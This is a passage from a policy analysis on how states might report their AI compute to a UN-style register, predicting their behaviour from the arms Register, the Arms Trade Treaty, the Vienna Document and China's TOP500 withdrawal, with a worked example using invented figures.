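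The top of the interval is almost four times the bottom, so this method could expose a declaration of 10,000 as false but not one that was 40 per cent too low. It also reveals little about who uses the chips, because the site probably serves many kinds of customer and a satellite cannot distinguish a ministry's work from a bank's.

Power figures are a reasonable guide to computing capacity if the type of chip is known. At Stargate Abilene, a large American site, Epoch AI found 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Applying that ratio to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts gives 734,000, only 6 per cent below Epoch AI's separate estimate that CoreWeave had 781,000 in operation. The same ratio would give Horinger about 147,000, or 80 per cent more than the detailed estimate, because Huawei's chips do less computation per unit of electricity. A declaration of megawatts alone would therefore make countries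 with inefficient chips appear to have more compute than they do.

Estimates for whole countries can be much worse. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published figures for China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, based on more than 1,000 sites, is over 24 gigawatts, but this includes data centres of every kind.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what outsiders can detect at different sizes when nobody is trying to hide anything:

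| Compute at the site | Power | Data centres worldwide with at least that much power | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Satellites mostly find it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Easy to confuse with other commercial buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | No distinctive outward sign |

The data-centre counts come from a 2023 study and include sites without AI chips. The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single test, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed the four below it, which is a small sample. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than researchers using open sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if deliberately concealed, though hiding one at the top of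 that range would be difficult.

A government's AI compute may well be spread across many modest sites. If so, outsiders would find it harder to check than the same amount of compute in private companies' giant data centres.

### China and the TOP500 list

The closest precedent for voluntary compute reporting is the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that researchers have published twice a year since 1993. Operators run a standard test called Linpack and submit their results. Many of the leading machines belong to government laboratories or national centres, so the list is a partial public record of state-backed computing power. Unlike states making a compute declaration, operators report to a research project rather than to other states. Linpack also measures speed at the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific computing, while AI mostly uses lower-precision numbers.

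China was once among the most active participants. TOP500 (2019) reported that it was extending its lead in the number of systems. It then stopped submitting its best machines, but sources disagree about when:

- insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates the change to 2017.
- Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts it around 2021.
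- The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* gives 2023.

The date of 2017 is too early for a general halt in Chinese submissions to the Top500, because China still had the most systems on the list in 2019. After 2017, no Chinese machine held first place again until 2026, which may explain the confusion. The best estimate for when China stopped submitting its leading machines seems to be 2021. Scientists had described two Chinese systems, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, in research papers, but the centres never submitted them. In the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, a co-founder of the list said that "nothing has been officially submitted", although the organisers knew the machines existed. China still had the most systems on the list at that point, but its total later fell steeply.

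| Edition | Chinese systems | American systems |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| November 2024 | 62 | 172 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Hsiao's *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions*. The 2026 figures come from *TOP500 June 2026* (Institute of Physics Belgrade, 2026) and *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026).

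A country's number of systems on the TOP500 can fall even if it withdraws none, because the list always has 500 places and faster new systems displace older ones. In November 2026, 27 systems joined the list, so 27 dropped out. At least 13 of those were Chinese, since China's total fell by 12 even though it had at least one new entry.

Beijing does not seem to have explained the change officially, and the evidence about its reasons is second-hand. The South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* cites an unnamed Chinese scientist involved in the work, who blamed worsening relations with the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers told Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, that they were not allowed to submit. The usual explanation is that China feared a high ranking would bring more American sanctions. The timing fits,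 since Washington had already put a leading supercomputing centre and a major manufacturer on its trade blacklist. It added another manufacturer, Inspur, in March 2023, and China's total fell by more than half between June 2023 and November 2024. The blacklisting could also have made new machines harder to build, so secrecy may not explain the whole decline.

A Chinese computing society still issued its own list of the country's top 100 machines. Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* reported that the 2024 edition had no new systems and left out the most powerful ones known to exist. The fastest machine listed reached 488 petaflops.

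In June 2026 China returned to the TOP500 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that took first place with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan's 1.809, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It still held first place in November, but TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes a smaller new entry from China Telecom that also uses Chinese processors.

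LineShine was convenient to disclose. Tom's Hardware points out that it uses no Western parts that Washington could cut off, and that its builders reportedly took no public money. The reported lack of public money would complicate a declaration of state compute, because the machine stands in a national supercomputing centre. The submission surprised analysts more than the speed did, and they thought China wanted recognition for its chip design.

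A register of AI chips could also easily miss LineShine, which has none. On a test closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's score. The TOP500 is not a good guide to the largest AI systems elsewhere either, because most big cloud companies do not submit theirs. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Standard that LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

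## What the record predicts for voluntary compute declarations

Suppose the UN General Assembly asked every member to report four figures each year: how much AI compute its government owns or has reserved, how much of that is military, how many AI chips the country imported, and how many its government bought from domestic makers. The arms record supports five predictions about how states would respond. No one has tested them, because no such register exists. The predictions, tests and confidence levels in this table are inferences from how states have handled arms reporting.

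| Prediction | What would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| More states will endorse reporting than report | In its third year, the register receives at least as many reports as it received votes | High |
| States will report chip imports better than military stocks and domestic production | In the third year, as many states declare military compute or domestic purchases as report imports | Fairly high |
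| Rivals will stop sharing when relations worsen | Two rivals keep exchanging the locations of government data centres through a serious military crisis | Fairly high for locations, low for national totals |
| One major exit will prompt others | A state with at least a fifth of the declared compute leaves, and no other large holder follows within two years | Moderate if only members see the data, low if the data are public |
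| Categories will lag behind the technology | After five years, the original definitions still cover nine-tenths of the AI chips sold that year | Fairly high |

### More states will endorse the register than report to it

In 2025, 150 states voted for the UN's arms Register, and it received 75 reports. A compute register would probably show a similar gap between votes and reports. A diplomat can vote on one instruction from the capital, but officials preparing a report need figures every year from the defence ministry, the intelligence services and whoever runs the national supercomputers. A vote in favour also earns some goodwill, while few people notice a missing report.

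A UNIDIR survey gives some support for this. Puscas reports that at a closed workshop in May 2024, delegates from a diverse group of states scored possible confidence-building measures for AI from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored 3.7 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Agreed principles for specific high-risk uses, for example in a politically binding document, scored 3.2 and 3.6. The delegates found the less demanding measure easier to accept but expected less from it. These differences are small, and the group was not a representative sample. None of the measures involved reporting quantities of compute, so the survey is only indirect evidence.

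The best reason to doubt the prediction is that governments like to announce AI supercomputers, so they might report compute more eagerly than arms. A ministry with three computer clusters also has much less to count than an army with thousands of vehicles. But this applies only to governments that have compute to report. Most UN members probably own very little AI compute and would have to report close to zero. States with nothing to report dropped out of the arms Register fastest.

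A box for nil reports would help somewhat. Most members of the Arms Trade Treaty use a form with boxes for nil exports and nil imports. Stohl and Bramlett examined 46 public reports on 2024 that used a version of this form. Four governments declared no transfers at all and nine declared no exports. Montenegro and South Africa left every box blank even though they reported transfers. It is also unclear whether the boxes bring in reports from governments that would otherwise have sent nothing.

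The evidence for a legal duty is better. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026) compared the treaty with the voluntary Register. For 2015, the first year of treaty reporting, 58 treaty members reported their small-arms transfers under the treaty, while only 23 states reported theirs to the Register. By 2025 the treaty figure had risen to 77. Nine African states had reported small-arms transfers at least once before the treaty, and eight more have done so since.

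However, sixteen treaty members have only ever submitted reports that the public cannot read, and seven of those that publish always combine some of their small-arms data. Keeping reports from the public would be less of a problem for compute if the main aim were to reassure other governments.

A bigger problem is that states can choose not to accept a duty to report. According to the Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat, 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters belong to the treaty. The United States and Russia are not members, and China is a member but has submitted only restricted reports. The treaty's members include 93 per cent of European states but only 23 per cent of Asian ones. A compute treaty with the same membership would lack the United States, which has the most AI compute, and much of the region that manufactures the chips.

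### Chip imports will be reported better than stocks and domestic production

In the arms Register, far more states report transfers than holdings or purchases from their own industries. Imports are easier to disclose because the supplier already knows about them and customs officers record them. A figure for military compute would give rivals information they could not easily get elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that states are least willing to be open in such cases.

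However, some states hide their imports when they feel threatened. Stohl and Bramlett found that Finland published its exports for 2023 but let only other treaty members see its imports. Poland's public report for 2024 left out imports of certain categories of weapons. Both countries border Russia and have been rearming quickly.

The objection is stronger for chips, because the United States restricts their export. A government declaring its imports would have to admit to any chips it had obtained despite these controls. So the prediction should hold for most importers, but perhaps not for China or Russia, whose imports their rivals would most want to know about.

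Reports from suppliers could fill many of these gaps, as they do in the arms Register. Chip production is even more concentrated than arms production. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Export reports from a handful of governments could therefore cover most new AI chips outside China. Dutch reports on ASML's machines would also show where new chip factories might open.

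Supplier reports have limits too. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the UN would have to find another way to include its exports. Exporters also hold back information during wars. At least five states (Australia, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland) withheld some details of their arms exports to Ukraine for 2024. Finally, an exporter usually knows who bought a chip but not who is using it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

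All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten governments hold 100 units of AI compute between them. State A holds 55 units, of which 30 are civilian and 24 use imported chips. State B holds 20, of which 5 are civilian and 12 use imported chips. Both states made the rest of their chips at home. The other eight governments hold 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 units, or 25 in total.

| Case | States reporting | Units covered | Share of compute covered |
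|---|---|---|---|
| The six smallest holders send nothing | 4 of 10 (40%) | 55 + 20 + 6 + 5 | 86% |
| A and B send nothing | 8 of 10 (80%) | 25 | 25% |
| All ten report, but A and B declare only civilian compute | 10 of 10 (100%) | 25 + 30 + 5 | 60% |
| A and B send nothing, but chip exporters report sales to them | 8 of 10 (80%) | 25 + 24 + 12 | 61% |

The share of states reporting is a poor guide to how much compute the register covers. Participation is twice as high when A and B send nothing as when the six smallest holders send nothing, but coverage is less than a third as high. The arms Register resembles the second case, since a minority of states report but their reports cover most of the trade. A compute register could easily show the opposite pattern, with many reports from states that own very little compute.

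Declarations can also mislead when every state participates. If A and B declare only civilian compute, B appears to have 5 units instead of 20, which is fewer than the third-largest holder's 6. If the form had a box for withheld information and B ticked it, readers would know that B had more than 5 units, though not how much more. Arms Trade Treaty forms have such a box, and 15 of the 50 governments that published a report for 2024 indicated, in the box or in a comment, that they had left out sensitive information.

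Exporters' reports raise coverage from 25 to 61 per cent without cooperation from A or B, but they miss the 39 units that A and B made at home. Coverage also reaches 61 per cent only if exporters can tell that a government is the buyer. If cloud companies bought half of the 36 imported units and rented them to the two governments, exporters could attribute only 18 units to A and B, and coverage would fall to 43 per cent.

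Combining partial declarations with exporters' reports helps more, but the two overlap. Some of A's imported chips may be the same ones it declares as civilian. At one extreme, all 24 of A's imported units are civilian and all 5 of B's civilian units are imported:

25 + 30 + 12 = 67 units

At the other extreme, none of the imported units are civilian:

25 + (30 + 24) + (5 + 12) = 96 units

The true coverage could be between 67 and 96 per cent. Readers could work out the overlap only if both sides listed the chips by model and buyer.

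### Rivals will stop sharing when relations worsen

Russia and Ukraine stopped exchanging Vienna Document data during their war, and China stopped submitting its best machines to the TOP500 as its relations with the United States deteriorated. A list of government data centres may reassure a neighbour when relations are good, but it may also help that neighbour choose targets in a crisis.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, published on the security website War on the Rocks, that mistrust can also create more mistrust. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections, which would also give inspectors a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Each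 number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, not a technical finding. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Daley applies this to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare large AI training runs. The same cycle would probably affect voluntary declarations of compute, although that is an inference:

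1. A government worries about what its figures will reveal, so it publishes few of them.
2. Its rival cannot tell whether the figures are complete.
3. Opponents of cooperation in the rival country cite this uncertainty and demand more detail.
4. The demand makes the reporting government more afraid of spying, so it becomes less willing to share.

AI could speed up the cycle by helping analysts combine seemingly harmless records of chip use with satellite images, power data and job advertisements to infer a laboratory's plans. A government also has to consider what future tools might extract from data it shares today.

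Russia and Ukraine both kept reporting their arms trade figures to the arms Register after 2014, which counts against this prediction. A single national figure for compute is more like those figures than like a list of bases, so states might keep reporting totals through a crisis that ended the exchange of locations.

A state that expects its lead in AI to be decisive has little reason to share information, even when relations are fairly good. Daley thinks competing states could still value advance warning of each other's progress if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

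#### Would neutral inspectors help?

Under the Vienna Document and Open Skies, members check one another. A neutral body could instead do the checking, keep sensitive details confidential, and tell members only whether a declaration seems correct. That arrangement might have partly addressed Russia's complaint that its Vienna Document data would reach Ukraine.

The historical evidence comes mainly from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, published by Uppsala University, which compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for treaties between two states. The researchers suggest that a neutral body avoids the difficulty of coordinating many mutual inspections,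 and that governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. The number of inspector-host pairs to coordinate grows quickly with membership, from two for two states to 90 (10 × 9) for ten.

These percentages reflect negotiators' choices and don't measure whether those choices worked. States that agreed to neutral inspectors may already have been more willing to accept scrutiny. Even a neutral body needs its members' trust, and Iraq had good reason to distrust inspection teams that the CIA had infiltrated.

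Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify problems specific to AI. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so a neutral body could struggle to hire and keep good staff. Members may also hesitate to request an inspection of a state with a powerful protector. The study proposes automatic triggers, so that unusual data on computing activity would lead to an inspection without any government having to accuse another. Such triggers seem sensible for a treaty, but states that only volunteer data would be unlikely to accept them.

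Inspectors would have to check both that declared chips exist and that a state has not hidden others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers both problems for agreements on the use of AI and concludes that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. Monitoring devices inside or attached to chips need much more research. The paper's methods are for operations that use thousands of chips for months, so they might not find a ministry's small cluster.

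Daley recommends limiting what inspectors can learn and letting the host check what they have recorded, but acknowledges that this may not work against a determined state. Daley also suggests testing methods jointly before negotiators become attached to their positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI chips change too quickly for such a slow process, so joint tests of compute monitoring would have to run in short cycles.

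### One major exit will prompt others

Russia left the Open Skies Treaty 13 months after the United States did. When a large member leaves, the others lose access to its information but must still share their own, which gives its rivals a reason to leave too.

The arms Register is strong evidence against a general version of this prediction. Reporting rose after China stopped in 1998. The US withdrew in January 2026, and the first reporting season since then shows little sign of a wave of departures. By 23 August, Nijs had counted 72 reports on 2025, compared with 76 on 2024, 72 on 2023 and 79 on 2022, and states had had at least a year longer to send late reports for the earlier years. But the totals do not show whether other large exporters kept reporting, and some governments may take longer to react.

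The prediction is therefore more likely to hold when only members can see the data. It may fail even then, because most Vienna Document members kept sharing data after Russia stopped.

The concentration of compute makes it somewhat more plausible that one large holder's departure would lead others to leave. In the invented example, B would report mainly to learn how much compute A has. If A left, B would still have to disclose its 20 units but would receive figures only for the eight small holders' combined 25 units. The arms trade has more large participants, so one departure usually removes less of the information that others want.

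Exchanges within a small group, such as the Vienna Document's, are a possible remedy. EU governments also tell one another when they refuse an arms export licence. Costa and Holtom note that some of these governments do not publish their refusals at home, and attribute the exchange to sufficient trust among the states.

The EU has suggested that neighbouring states could report under the Arms Trade Treaty simultaneously, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (2026). For compute, simultaneous reporting would spare any government from disclosing its figures before learning that its rivals had published nothing. The EU also supported an informal "sounding board" where governments could discuss reporting problems in confidence. Neither idea has a track record yet.

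The small groups that work best consist mainly of friendly states, which is a particular drawback for compute. A small group could cover most of the world's compute only if it included the United States, and could reassure the main rivals only if it also included China. At UNIDIR's 2024 workshop, some participants warned that separate regional groups would develop their own standards, which would be "impossible" to turn into common ones later. Others pointed out that regional measures had worked well in cybersecurity.

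Members of a small exchange should at least agree in advance what happens to shared data when a member leaves. The Open Skies treaty did not settle this. A ban on passing data to former members would be hard to enforce, but it would give a departing state's rivals one less excuse to leave too.

### Categories will lag behind the technology

The arms Register's seven main categories date from 1991, largely because its expert groups can recommend changes only by consensus.

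States use the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate export controls on arms and on technology with military uses. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto prevented the group from agreeing on several additions to its control lists. A growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls on items that members had proposed or discussed. Willing governments can therefore work around a veto, although their lists may then differ. If states reported to a compute register using different lists, their national totals would be harder to compare.

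Reviews every three years, as in the arms Register, would be too slow for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997. Between one three-year review and the next, AI would therefore go through:

36 ÷ 24 = 1.5 cycles to 36 ÷ 6 = 6 cycles

A common unit such as the H100-equivalent would reduce the problem of definition, and states may not need precise definitions. Participants in UNIDIR's workshop noted that governments had agreed on confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon.

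These are good reasons to expect a shorter lag than in arms reporting, but someone would still have to rate every new chip and decide which ones count. Some AI work may move to chips that the form doesn't cover, such as those in consumer computers. The amount of compute may also become a worse guide to what a state can do with it. Daley points out that more efficient methods can produce a stronger model from the same compute, and that some models gain abilities by working longer on each problem, without further training.

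A form could stay useful for longer if officials listed the model and number of their chips instead of a converted total. Readers could then apply the conversion they considered best and change it later. Some governments already provide comparable detail on weapons. Costa and Holtom found that 49 Arms Trade Treaty members had given the type or model of their small arms. A UN expert group recommended in 2025 that states do the same in the arms Register, since categories alone can hide large differences in capability. However, rivals would also learn more from a list of models, including which suppliers a government depends on.

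### Where the comparison with weapons fails

AI compute differs from tanks and aircraft in ways that could make the arms record a poor guide. Of these differences, only the small number of suppliers clearly makes declarations easier. The verdicts in the table are inferences.

| Difference | Effect on declarations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few states hold most of the compute | Easier for a small exchange, harder for a worldwide register | A few reports could cover most compute, but one refusal could remove more than half |
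| Companies own most of it | Harder | Governments rent compute and may lack figures for private data centres |
| A few companies make the chips | Easier | Exporters' reports can reveal purchases that buyers do not declare |
| Chips soon become outdated | Mostly harder | Definitions and stock figures need frequent updates |
| The same chips serve many purposes | Harder | A total does not show what the government intends to do |

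Private ownership of compute causes problems that arms registers have mostly avoided. A government can order its army to count tanks, but it may need a law or a contract to get figures from a cloud company, which may regard them as trade secrets. Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, according to Daley, who also cites disagreements over biodefence and export controls.

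A register limited to state compute would avoid some of these disputes but leave out most of the world's AI chips. Including private compute would cover more of them and let outsiders compare the totals with company accounts. It would also require much more cooperation from companies, so fewer governments might report.

Delayed publication could make some states more willing to report their AI compute, because chips have a short life. An old list of tanks may remain sensitive, since a 30-year-old tank can still be useful in a war. A government gives away much less by publishing its AI compute from two years ago, because it will probably have replaced or added many chips since. But figures old enough to be safe to publish would also give neighbours little warning of a build-up.

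The most serious difference is probably that AI chips have many uses. Daley cites Vaynman and Volpe, who compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to identify, with biotechnology equipment. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre is as easy to find as a silo, but the work inside it is as hard to identify as the contents of a fermenter.

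To verify a simple declaration of stocks, inspectors would only need to count chips. A single total would be safer to publish than a breakdown by use, but it would reassure a rival less.
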